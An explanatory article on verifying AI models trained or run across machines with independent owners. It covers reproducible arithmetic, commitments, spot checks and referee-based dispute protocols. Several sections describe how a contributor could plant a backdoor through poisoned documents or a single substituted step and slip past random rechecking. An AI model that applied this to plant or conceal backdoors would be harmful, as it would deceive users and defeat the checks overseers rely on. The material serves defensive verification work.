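# Verifying AI models whose computation is spread across many machines

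## How a model is spread across machines, and what there is to verify

Most large AI models are trained in one or a few data centres controlled by a single company. Since about 2024, several start-ups have instead trained models on machines scattered across the internet, whose owners have never met and have no particular reason to trust one another. Other networks let strangers run a finished model together. Anyone who depends on the result, such as a customer, a fellow contributor or a regulator, wants to know that the machines did the work their owners claim, with the model and data their owners claim, but can't inspect the machines in person. Whoever does this check is called the verifier.

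A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. Running the model on an input is called inference. The computer turns the text into numbers, passes them through the layers in order, and uses the last layer's output to calculate the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The numbers that one layer passes to the next are called activations. Each training step starts with the same pass through the layers, called the forward pass. The program then compares the prediction with the actual next token, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. These values make up the gradient, which the program uses to shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training a large model takes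 hundreds of thousands of steps.

Engineers can share this work among machines by giving each machine a whole copy of the model or by cutting the model into slices.

### Whole copies

Under data parallelism, every node (one participant's machine or group of machines) holds a copy of the whole model and trains it on different data. In the standard version, the nodes average their gradients after every step to keep the copies in sync. This is quick inside a data centre but far too slow over home connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by a research institute that tracks AI trends, assumes a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, nodes would need about eight days to exchange one update for a model of 671 billion parameters, and about 5,000 years for the 235,000 updates of a full training run.

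Two changes brought the exchange within reach of ordinary connections: nodes now exchange data much less often, and they send far less of it each time. Covenant-72B, a model of 72 billion parameters, used both. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how the company Covenant AI trained it over the internet with whoever chose to join. Up to twenty nodes begin a round with identical weights. Each has at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so these are not home computers. For twenty minutes every node trains alone and takes 30 steps on its own portion of web text. The node then subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The difference is the pseudo-gradient, a single summary of 30 steps. The nodes upload their pseudo-gradients, download the others, and all apply the same update:

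new weights = old weights − α × (average of the pseudo-gradients)

Without compression, the new model would be the average of the separate ones whenever α is 1, as it is for most of the run.

The pseudo-gradient of a 72-billion-parameter model is as large as the model, so the nodes compress it. Each node divides it into blocks of 4,096 values, keeps the 64 largest in each block, rounds each of those to 2 bits and uses another 12 bits to record its position. This shrinks each block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The node stores whatever it left out and adds most of it to the next round's pseudo-gradient, so it eventually sends small changes that persist.

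Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, with each node limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up, so that the chips spent about 94.5% of the time computing. These figures are inconsistent as printed. One compressed pseudo-gradient is about 2 gigabytes, so a node that fetches nineteen of them at 500 megabits per second needs about ten minutes. If the limits are really in megabytes per second, the download takes about 75 seconds, close to the reported time, but few homes have a link that fast. Either way, the chips would spend most of their time computing, since even ten-minute exchanges would leave them two thirds of the time. The chips training INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, spent 82% of the time computing, with 38 minutes for each 100 local steps followed by about eight minutes of exchange.

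Models perform somewhat worse when the nodes training them work alone for longer. According to Epoch AI, nodes using DiLoCo, the method behind these runs, can take up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of performance, but the loss grows with the number of nodes. Going from one node to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the training computation by a third, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 nodes would need six times the computation to reach the same result.

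Averaging less often also leaves the verifier with less evidence. When nodes average after every step, each node has to produce a gradient every time. In Covenant-72B, a node works unobserved for twenty minutes and then submits a single weight difference, with 63 of every 64 values left out.

### Slices

Data parallelism requires every node to have enough memory for the whole model. In pipeline parallelism, the nodes divide the model's layers among themselves, and each node passes its activations to the next. Each node's group of layers is its slice (papers usually call it a stage). A node needs memory only for its slice, so people with consumer graphics cards can take part.

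*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters split into seven slices. It is the largest public example that the paper describes in full. Many nodes hold copies of each slice. A coordinating program, which holds no weights and needs no graphics card, takes a sample of text and picks a node that holds the first slice, favoring fast ones. That node runs its layers and returns the activations. The coordinator forwards them to a node that holds the second slice, and so on until a node with the last slice computes the loss. The coordinator then goes back through the same nodes in reverse order, sending each one the activations that had entered its slice and the error signal from the slice above. Because the node kept nothing from the forward pass, it repeats that pass, computes the gradient for its own layers, and returns an error signal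 for the slice below.

Once the nodes that hold a given slice have together processed 2,048 samples, each updates its own copy. Every 20 steps they average their weights to keep the copies similar. Updating copies separately between averages can't reduce the traffic between slices, because activations have to cross the internet for every sample. Pluralis, the company behind the run, reduces that traffic by forcing the activations into a small subspace, which makes the messages about a hundred times smaller.

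According to its developers' measurements, the system ran for 40 days with 330 contributor nodes, through 669 arrivals and 607 departures, and reached 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. The routing matters most for verification, because each sample passes through seven machines, quite possibly with seven owners, and the next sample probably takes a different path.

Inference over slices works the same way, but without the backward pass. In Petals, an open-source system, volunteers each serve a few consecutive layers of a large model. For each new token, the user's computer sends activations through a chain of volunteers who together cover all the layers, and the user sees only the numbers that come back.

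### Distributed or decentralised

None of these techniques depends on who owns the computers. A company can use them to link its own data centres, and has good reason to, because few single sites can supply several gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers splitting one huge training run across several regions of the electricity grid for this reason. The article, like many others, calls this arrangement "decentralized", although one company owns all of it.

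Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that policy debates suffer from this confusion and propose to separate the terms. They use "distributed" for training that runs across physically distant sites with a central entity in charge, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" for training that runs on computers provided by a community, without a central coordinator. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, make much the same distinction between organisational and community-driven training, but call both decentralised.

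Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol has fully met their stricter condition, the absence of any coordinator. Their own example of decentralised training, INTELLECT-1, admitted only approved participants. Avraham and colleagues write of Pluralis-8B that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". The existing runs are better classified by a looser test, which counts training as decentralised if the nodes have many independent owners. Verification is hard because the owners are independent, whether or not a company coordinates the run.

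By that test, these are the runs with the best documentation:

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Division | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | whole copies | approved nodes, up to 14 |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | whole copies | approved nodes |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | about 1.1 trillion | whole copies | open; at least 70 participants, up to 20 per round |
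| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | seven slices | open; 330 contributor nodes |

The figures for Pluralis-8B come from Avraham and colleagues, and the rest come from Lidin and colleagues. Each group has a system of its own in the table.

0G Labs (2026) claims a larger run. In a press release from the week when Covenant-72B was in the news, the company says it trained a model of 107 billion parameters in July 2025 over links of 1 gigabit per second. It calls the research peer-reviewed but names only a preprint server as the place of publication. It emphasizes model size and link speed, neither of which shows that the nodes had independent owners. The company also said it was retraining the model in public and would release all weights and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), which outsiders could then examine. Until then, Covenant-72B is the safer one to cite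 as the largest run.

All of these models are small compared with those of the leading laboratories. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of what xAI's Grok 4 required. Covenant-72B used roughly 4.8 × 10²³, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Epoch found that the computation used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch doubts that this will happen, mainly because the networks would have to gather so many chips.

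### Five claims

"Is this model verified?" has no single answer, because people want different things from the check. There are at least five claims that someone might make about a model and that someone else might want to test:

1. The computation took place as declared. This property is execution integrity.
2. The answers came from this model and no other.
3. The training used this data and no other.
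4. The model behaves acceptably.
5. No undeclared run exists.

The operator of a network that pays contributors cares most about the computation. A customer who pays for answers from a large model wants to know that a smaller model didn't produce them. A hospital that shares its records cares about the data, and a regulator may care most about unannounced runs.

Proof of one claim leaves the others open. Suppose the owner of a node in a run like Covenant-72B can prove beyond doubt that the node took the agreed starting weights, ran 30 steps of the agreed program on a certain file of text, and arrived at the pseudo-gradient it uploaded. This proof doesn't show where the text came from. The owner may have added a few thousand documents that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. Such hidden behaviour, which appears only when the input contains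 a chosen trigger, is called a backdoor.

Even if the owner also proves that the file is exactly the one the network assigned, the file may already have contained poisoned documents, since anyone can put up a web page. Training correctly on poisoned text produces a model with a backdoor, so someone has to test how the finished model behaves. Even if the model passes a test good enough to find any backdoor, the result holds only for the weights on the tester's machine, and a firm that sells access can still serve a cheaper model under the same name. None of these proofs shows what the node's chips did for the rest of the day, or what ran on a different cluster whose owner never declared anything.

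It doesn't work backwards either. A model can pass every behavioural test although a third of the contributors drew their pay and did nothing.

### What a single operator supplies

A company that trains a model in its own buildings may lie about any of the five claims, but a verifier has ordinary ways to catch it. Most of these are unavailable when no single company owns the machines.

The first thing an operator loses in an open run is control of the hardware. An operator can install monitors on its own machines and let an inspector in, but Avraham and colleagues note that the operator of an open run has no privileged access to contributors' machines. Their software therefore monitors itself and shuts down when, for example, the graphics card fails or invalid values appear in the gradients. This works against broken machines, but an owner could alter the software, so protection against tampering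 depends on a gatekeeper service that verifies the package before admitting the node.

Open Athena, the organisation behind the Marin project, began training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. Hall (2026) explains in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Open Athena documents the entire run in public, including the architecture, the data and the predicted loss. An outsider can therefore compare the actual loss with a forecast made before the run. An earlier Marin model came within 1% of its forecast. These logs are still the operator's own records, but there is only one set, and one party is responsible if they are false. In Pluralis-8B, by contrast, the nodes of a slice decide when to take a step by adding up sample counts that each node publishes about itself.

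A company also has its staff's names and contracts, and can dismiss or sue them. Covenant-72B instead has at least 70 identifiers on a blockchain (a shared public ledger). Lidin and colleagues treat 70 as a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identifier can pass from one person to another. But one person can also register several identifiers, so the number of people could be smaller.

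A single operator has a complete copy of the weights, which a verifier can ask to test. Every node has such a copy under data parallelism, but only part of the model when it is split into slices. Avraham and colleagues say that no participant in Pluralis-8B ever held the whole model, which seems right for the contributors. But the company's nodes regularly saved checkpoints to cloud storage so that newcomers could load the slice they had joined, and whoever controlled the storage could presumably have put the slices together. Pluralis wants future models whose weights nobody can extract. If it succeeds, a verifier could test the whole model only by sending it questions through the network.

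Finally, a system with one operator can be stopped in one place. Kryś and colleagues distinguish a network that synchronises through one server from a network in which an organisation assigns and monitors the work. A true peer-to-peer network has neither centre, and they warn that it might offer no obvious point of intervention (it would also be harder to detect). Today's runs are not yet fully peer-to-peer. In Pluralis-8B, only Pluralis's own nodes did the averaging. Covenant-72B depended on Cloudflare's storage service and on a validator, a program that scored the contributions and chose which to include. Shutting these down would have halted the run, at least for a while.

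### Commitments, and whom to trust

Since the verifier can't watch the machines, many checks begin with a commitment, a short fingerprint of some data that the owner of the machines publishes in advance so that later changes to the data can be detected. A hash function computes the fingerprint by turning a file of any length into, typically, 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same result. When the verifier later asks for the file, the owner hands it over, and the verifier computes the fingerprint again and compares. The owner must commit before learning which part the verifier will inspect, because otherwise the owner could do that part properly and fake the rest. If the data is easy to guess, the owner should also mix in a random number before hashing, or an outsider could hash guesses until one matches the fingerprint.

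A training run produces far too many items to publish a fingerprint for each, so the owner can publish one fingerprint, called a Merkle root, that covers them all. To compute it, the owner hashes every item, hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one remains. To show that a document was among a million, the owner supplies the document and the 20 neighbouring fingerprints along its path to the root, which total 640 bytes. The verifier recomputes the path and checks whether it ends at the published root.

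The owner usually also signs the root so that nobody can disown it. Older signature schemes, such as RSA, are much more vulnerable to quantum computers than hash functions are, which matters if a training record has to stay reliable for many years. *AI #197*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that US agencies and firms including Amazon, Google and OpenAI are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography.

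A commitment shows only that data hasn't changed since its owner committed to it. An owner can commit to nonsense, so somebody still has to examine the data, and every scheme for doing so relies on some assumption about the people involved.

Some schemes assume an honest majority. Several nodes do the same work, or vote on it, and the most common answer wins. This is simple, but in an open network one person can join under a hundred names, so the designers have to count something that costs money, such as computing power or deposits, rather than names.

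Other schemes need only one honest node, however many others cheat. Any participant may challenge a result, and a referee with little computing power settles the dispute. This works provided that the honest node checks the result, can get the data it needs, and raises its challenge before the deadline.

A third group of schemes assumes that owners cheat only for profit. Suppose that skipping some work saves an owner an amount g, that a check catches the cheat with probability p, and that an owner who is caught loses a deposit D along with the saving. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

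p × D > (1 − p) × g

If the verifier catches one cheat in twenty and the skipped work is worth $10, any deposit above $190 is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average. The verifier can therefore leave most of the work unchecked. The calculation fails for an owner who wants something other than the $10. Someone who hopes to plant a backdoor in a model that millions of people will use may be willing to lose the deposit.

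## Rerunning the work through spot checks and disputes

A verifier can catch a false result by redoing the work and comparing. If a node claims that 30 training steps turned one set of weights into another, the verifier can load the same starting weights and the same text, run the same 30 steps, and check whether the new weights have the fingerprint that the node committed to. A mismatch shows up whether the owner skipped steps, changed the data or had a faulty memory chip. But rerunning everything doubles the computing cost, and two machines often end up with different weights even when nobody cheats. The verifier has to solve the problem of differing weights first, because changing one bit of a file changes its whole fingerprint.

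### Why honest machines disagree

Computers store a model's weights and activations as floating-point numbers, which resemble scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. After each addition, the chip rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. A common 16-bit format, FP16, goes up to 65,504, and the numbers it can store near that limit are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show what this does to a sum of three numbers:

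(65,504 + (−65,504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + ((−65,504) + 1) = 65,504 + (−65,504) = 0

In the second line, the inner sum should be −65,503. FP16 can't represent that number, so the chip rounds it to −65,504 and the 1 is lost. Both answers follow the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

In a real model the discrepancy is usually in the last digit or two. But each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products, and each training step starts from the previous step's results, so small differences grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU (the graphics chips that do most AI computation). Even with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings, the weights drifted further apart as training went on.

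Chips add numbers in different orders because they are built differently. An ordinary processor may work through a long sum from end to end. A GPU splits the sum among thousands of parallel units and then combines their subtotals, and where it splits the sum depends on how many units it has and how much fast memory they share. The order also depends on software, because libraries contain several programs for the same multiplication and choose one based on the size of the matrices, the hardware and sometimes a quick speed test. Some of these programs combine the subtotals in whatever order the units finish, so even a single GPU may produce different results from one run to the next.

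Changing the number of GPUs also changes where sums are split. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 8 billion parameters on both two and four GPUs and compared its predictions before any training. Some of the predicted tokens differed, and eighteen times as many differed with a 4-bit number format as with the usual 16-bit one. The trend towards smaller number formats, which make training cheaper, therefore makes reruns harder to compare.

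A fixed order alone wouldn't remove every difference. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other causes. Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different makes of chip. Even two Nvidia GPUs can differ in the circuits that multiply matrices. Badash and colleagues give an example in which the product of two four-number lists is 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

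Donaghy and colleagues call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible if it gives exactly the same bits on different kinds of machine. A company that reruns its own work needs only determinism, but a verifier in an open network may well have a different chip from the node it is checking, in which case it needs reproducibility.

The verifier could instead accept any result that is close enough. This is a common way to check single answers from a model. But over a long training run, honest results drift so far apart that a tolerance wide enough to accept them leaves plenty of room for cheating. Badash and colleagues also point out that nobody has shown that small tolerances are safe against someone who deliberately exploits them.

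### Getting every machine to the same bits

Gensyn, a company that builds a network for verifiable AI computation, has a software library called RepOps (short for reproducible operators) that makes every machine add in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so the GPU can compute the entries side by side in any order, but RepOps makes it add the terms within each entry from first to last. This reduces parallelism, which makes the GPU somewhat slower.

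How much RepOps slows computation depends on the test. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) says in its introduction that RepOps adds less than 30% to the time of large matrix products. Its later benchmarks show about 35% on one Nvidia card, the T4, and 60–70% on another, the RTX 3090, so the 30% looks optimistic. With a complete Llama language model of 1 billion parameters, RepOps added 58% to inference time and 67% to training time on an A100, a data-centre GPU. On the T4, which has less memory, it added 218% and 374%.

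All these tests used one GPU at a time and 32-bit numbers. Large models train on many GPUs, mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the chips process in special high-speed circuits. Gensyn has since tested RepOps under those conditions and found a much larger overhead. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens using 48 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Training was 6.8 times slower than optimised 16-bit training with PyTorch, the standard software, on eight GPUs, and 5.2 times slower on all 48. The gap is smaller on 48 GPUs only because PyTorch loses more of its speed to network delays.

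These figures depend on doing the large matrix products with 8-bit integers, which the team used because RepOps with 16-bit floating-point numbers was about 12 times slower than PyTorch on eight GPUs. After 400 billion tokens, the loss was about 0.2 higher than in a 16-bit comparison run. The speed comparison also leaves out the time the team spent computing a fingerprint of the model's state, about six seconds at every step. With fingerprints included, training on 48 GPUs reached 169,400 tokens per second, 6.7 times slower than the 1,136,000 that PyTorch reached without them.

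Others can check Gensyn's distributed training run on different hardware. The software fixes the order of the training text, however many GPUs share it, and the order in which the GPUs' gradients are added together. An auditor can therefore redo the work of all 48 GPUs one after another on a single machine, which may be an Nvidia card, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, and should get exactly the published result.

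Gensyn made these measurements of its own product, and it has a commercial interest in the results. According to its project filing on Blockworks, its reproducible software now runs the AI models that settle bets on the company's prediction markets. The OPEN-1B figures are unflattering, though, which is some reason to believe them.

Srivastava and colleagues had earlier tried to make the results match without controlling the order. They had each GPU compute in 64-bit precision and round the result to 32 bits after every layer, hoping that rounding would remove the differences. It usually does, but not when the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if two machines compute 2.4999 and 2.5001 and round to whole numbers, they get 2 and 3. To prevent this, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. Doing this for every number would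 create new errors. If the trainer computes 2.9999 and the auditor computes 3.0001, both would normally round to 3, but an auditor that copied the trainer and rounded up would get 4. The trainer therefore logs a direction only when the number is far enough from the nearest value it can round to.

The method produced identical weights across all pairs of three Nvidia GPUs (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The trainer also had to store about 20 megabytes of rounding choices for each step of GPT-2 and about 100 for ResNet-50. The auditor needed only around 20 to 25 of these choices, but the trainer had to store them all because nobody knew in advance which ones those would be.

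A dishonest trainer might exploit the log by picking rounding choices that lead to a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little power, because every model it could choose was trained on the agreed data with the agreed settings, and these models differ less from one another than models trained on the same data in a different order. They leave open exactly what an attacker could achieve. Their scheme is now mainly of historical interest, because it was built for 32-bit results on a single GPU and needs even higher precision during training.

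If the trainer and the verifier have the same hardware, determinism is enough, and it adds far less overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. The tests used deterministic versions of the kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs for each operation. Each training step took 1.6% longer with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. The slowdown grows with sequence length because most of it comes from the backward pass of attention, the operation that compares each token with the others in its sequence.

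In those tests, every GPU computed complete matrix products. When several GPUs in one server share each product, as they often do for the largest models, the available deterministic settings cut the speed of communication between them by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this could make each step take 6–10% longer, and they propose, but haven't built, a custom program to avoid the slowdown.

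Hawkeye leaves the trainer's software unchanged and gives the extra work to the verifier. Badash and colleagues worked out exactly how Nvidia's matrix circuits add and round, so that an ordinary processor can reproduce their results bit for bit. To find the order of addition, they fill some positions of a sum with huge numbers that cancel out and the rest with tiny ones. The tiny numbers survive intact if the circuit adds the huge numbers to each other first, but rounding loses some of them if it mixes the two groups. Repeating this for every possible group reveals the whole order. The resulting simulator matched every matrix product they tested, up to 4,096 by 4,096, on three generations of Nvidia GPU. The method adds almost no overhead for the trainer, but ordinary processors are slow, and the verifier must know which GPU did the work. The verifier also needs other tools for operations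 other than matrix products, which the simulator doesn't cover.

The newest approach makes the order of addition irrelevant. In the 4-bit format that Rhyner and colleagues use, each number is one of fifteen values, such as 0.5, −3 or 6, multiplied by a power of two that it shares with the other 31 numbers in its block. Products of these numbers are all whole multiples of some small unit. The GPU adds them in a 32-bit format that can hold any whole number of units up to about 16.8 million (2²⁴). If the absolute values of all the terms add up to less than that, no partial sum needs rounding, and every order gives the same answer. Their software, CertiSum, uses statistics that take little compute to confirm this for as many results as it can, and otherwise calculates the sum exactly by a slower method.

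Rhyner and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with identical results on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200, and across several ways of dividing the work among the AMD chips. Fixing the order of operations alone can't achieve this, because the two manufacturers' chips round intermediate results differently. On models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the method made training steps take 11.8–60.5% longer with larger inputs and 15.4–77.3% longer with smaller ones.

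The percentages look comparable side by side, but they come from very different tests:

| Method | What the test used | Added training time | Who can rerun it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, Arun and colleagues | 1 billion parameters, one A100, 32-bit | 67% over 32-bit PyTorch | owners of various Nvidia GPUs |
| Fixed order, Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion parameters, 8 to 48 H100s, 8-bit | 420–580% over 16-bit PyTorch | owners of Nvidia, Apple or ordinary processors |
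| Logged rounding, Srivastava and colleagues | up to 117 million parameters, one older GPU | 20–40%, plus the log | owners of the three GPUs tested |
| Deterministic kernels, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, eight H100s | 1.6–8.2% | owners of the same GPUs in the same arrangement |
| Exact sums, Rhyner and colleagues | 8 to 14 billion parameters, AMD chips, 4-bit | 11.8–60.5% over inexact 4-bit training | owners of the AMD and Nvidia chips tested |

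The choice depends mostly on how much the hardware varies. The nodes in Covenant-72B all had B200 chips, so a verifier with B200s and the same software could in principle use deterministic kernels, with an overhead of a few per cent. A network of assorted home computers has to accept the overhead of making results reproducible across different hardware. The OPEN-1B figure is the best guide to that overhead, since it is the only one in the table that compares a cross-hardware method with the fastest ordinary way to train the same model. CertiSum may reduce the overhead considerably, but so far it works only with one 4-bit format on recent chips.

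### How many steps to recheck

Once honest results match, a verifier can save money by rechecking only a sample of the steps. The calculation about deposits assumed a chance of catching a cheat. If the sample is random, that chance can be calculated from the size of the sample and the number of false steps.

Suppose the node has committed to its state after every step, and the verifier then rechecks each step with probability p, choosing independently and at random. A step is false if its result doesn't follow from its starting state and the agreed data. A single false step escapes with probability 1 − p. If there are m false steps, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^m, so the verifier finds at least one with probability

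1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 1%, the chance of catching a node is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, if it has 300 false steps, but 1% if it has only one.

| Share rechecked | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 100 false steps | 300 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

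The formula depends on the number of false steps rather than the length of the run. The number of false steps depends on what the cheater is trying to achieve.

Spot checks work very well against owners who want to be paid for work they haven't done, because skipping steps is only worthwhile if they skip a lot of them. If an owner skips a third of 10,000 steps, the chance that a 1% check misses all 3,333 false ones is about 3 in 10¹⁵. An owner who skips only ten steps escapes detection nine times in ten, but saves just a thousandth of the work.

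A saboteur may need to falsify only one step. Suppose an owner privately trains a different model with a backdoor and substitutes its weights at step 5,000. Every other step is genuine, including the later ones, because each follows correctly from its starting weights. A verifier who rechecks 1% of steps has a 1% chance of finding the substitution, and would need to recheck 95% of the run to have a 95% chance.

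A substitution like this changes the weights far more than an ordinary step does, so the verifier can recheck the largest changes as well as a random sample. Hengrui Jia and colleagues built Proof-of-Learning on this idea in 2021. As Arun and colleagues describe it, the trainer stores checkpoints, and the verifier reruns the stretches of training where the weights changed most. Proof-of-Training-Data, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, instead tests whether each checkpoint has partly memorised the text it was supposedly just trained on. Neither method requires bit-for-bit matches, which was an advantage when no one could produce such matches without heavy overhead. Later work undermined the guarantees of such methods. Proof-of-Training-Data resists several known attacks, according to Srivastava and colleagues, but depends on models briefly overfitting their latest data, which they may not always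 do.

A saboteur can avoid large changes to the weights by training on a few poisoned documents, which move the weights about as much as honest data would. Donaghy and colleagues cite research in which a small, nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model's training set. One training step of OPEN-1B used 1,152 sequences of text, which could include many poisoned ones. It is uncertain whether a backdoor planted in a single step would survive the rest of training, but a verifier who has to rule out sabotage can't assume it would fade.

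The formula also leaves out the extra machine time needed to make the work reproducible and to recheck part of it. Since the owner doesn't know which steps the verifier will choose, the node has to run all of them reproducibly. With an overhead of 67%, as in the test with the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the node's own work takes 1.67 times as much machine time as ordinary training, and rechecking 1% of it adds less than 0.02. Nearly all the extra time goes to making the work reproducible, so a method like Hawkeye, which leaves the original work at full speed, could be valuable even if each recheck is very slow.

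Spot checks also require storage, because the verifier needs the full state from which each chosen step began. Gensyn published a fingerprint for every step of OPEN-1B but a full checkpoint only every 100 steps, so an auditor who wants to check step 4,750 must load the checkpoint from step 4,700 and replay 50 steps. Rechecking whole blocks of 100 steps makes more sense, but then m in the formula stands for the number of blocks that contain a false step. A cheat who puts 100 false steps in one block is therefore as hard to catch as one who falsifies a single step.

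At the speeds that Donaghy and colleagues report, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay one step, about a day for a block of 100, and nearly two and a half years for all of the roughly 85,000. They propose sharing the work among many volunteers, each of whom certifies a few steps. Someone would have to allocate the steps, because volunteers choosing at random would need about a million checks to cover every step at least once. A volunteer can also report a match without running anything, so the network needs a way to decide whom to believe when two people report different results.

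### Settling a dispute

If a node and an auditor disagree, a trusted third party can act as referee and settle the matter by repeating far less than the whole computation, as Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed in 2013. This matters because a client with access to a trusted party that could repeat the whole computation could have asked it to do the training in the first place. If two machines start from the same state and finish in different ones, there must be a first operation where their results differ. The referee has to find that operation and repeat only that one.

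Arun and colleagues adapted this idea to AI models in a system called Verde, developed at Gensyn alongside RepOps. The client gives two or more nodes the same job, specifying the initial weights, the training data, the order of operations and the settings. The referee also knows these but is assumed to lack the computing power to train the model, and it can be the client's own computer. Each node trains the model and sends the referee the fingerprint of its result. If the fingerprints match, the client accepts the result and pays. If they differ, the dispute begins.

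The referee needs to find the first step at which the two nodes disagree. During training, each node saved checkpoints at agreed points. Suppose the run had 8,000 steps and each node saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. Each node sends the referee the fingerprints of all 20. The fingerprints match up to step 2,800 and differ at step 3,200. Both nodes return to their checkpoint from step 2,800, rerun the next 400 steps, and send a fingerprint every 20 steps. These match up to step 2,960 and differ at step 2,980. The nodes rerun those 20 steps and send a fingerprint after each one. These match up to step 2,971 and differ at step 2,972. At 32 bytes per fingerprint, each node has sent less than 2 kilobytes in total.

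Each node has repeated 400 + 20 = 420 steps, or 5.25% of the run. In general, with N checkpoints at each level, the share that a node has to repeat is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

For N = 20 this comes to 5.3%, and for N = 100 to 1.0%. More checkpoints mean less repetition but more storage. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 32 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, so 20 checkpoints need 640 gigabytes and 100 need 3.2 terabytes. Arun and colleagues give roughly the same figures, but training needs more storage. To resume from a checkpoint, a node also needs the state of the optimiser (the program that turns gradients into weight changes), and the common optimiser Adam keeps two extra numbers for every weight. This triples the storage to about 1.9 terabytes for N = 20 and 9.6 for N = 100.

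Computing the fingerprints takes much less work. Fingerprinting an 8-billion-parameter model and its optimiser state takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip. This is negligible for 20 or 100 checkpoints but would be a burden after every step, which is the main reason for searching in several rounds.

**Finding the operation.** The nodes agree on the state before step 2,972 but disagree on the state after it. One step of a large model is still too much for the referee to repeat, but it consists of many operations, such as matrix products and additions, each with inputs from earlier ones. Both nodes rerun the step, fingerprint every operation, including its type, inputs and outputs, and send the referee the complete list of fingerprints in a fixed order.

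At this point a dishonest node might change its account of the step to one it could defend. Verde prevents this by making each checkpoint's fingerprint a Merkle root over the operations of the step that produced it. The referee recomputes the root from each node's list of operations and checks that it matches the root that node gave in the earlier search. It then finds the first operation on which the lists differ and asks both nodes for the details of that operation.

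**Deciding who is wrong.** The two descriptions can differ in only a few ways:

- If they name different operations or connect them differently, the referee consults the client's specification.
- If they give different inputs, the referee traces where the input should have come from. For weights or training data, it asks for a Merkle proof that the input belongs to the agreed starting state or data. For a number from an earlier operation, it looks up that operation's output, on which both nodes have already agreed.
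- If the inputs match and the outputs don't, the referee does the operation itself and compares.

A node that trained on text of its own choosing would typically fail the check on its inputs, since it couldn't prove that the text belonged to the client's data. A node that copied old weights instead of computing new ones would fail the check on its outputs. To check outputs, the referee may have to multiply large matrices, but it can break the largest products into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that a single operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

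The referee must get the same bits as an honest node, so the problems with floating-point numbers return. RepOps solves them if the nodes used it too. If the nodes used standard software on a known type of Nvidia GPU, the referee might use Hawkeye to imitate the GPU, since it has only one matrix product to check. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, could also act as referee, so that nobody would have to trust a particular person. But Ethereum, the best-known platform for such contracts, doesn't support floating-point arithmetic directly, and Arun and colleagues leave this version to future work.

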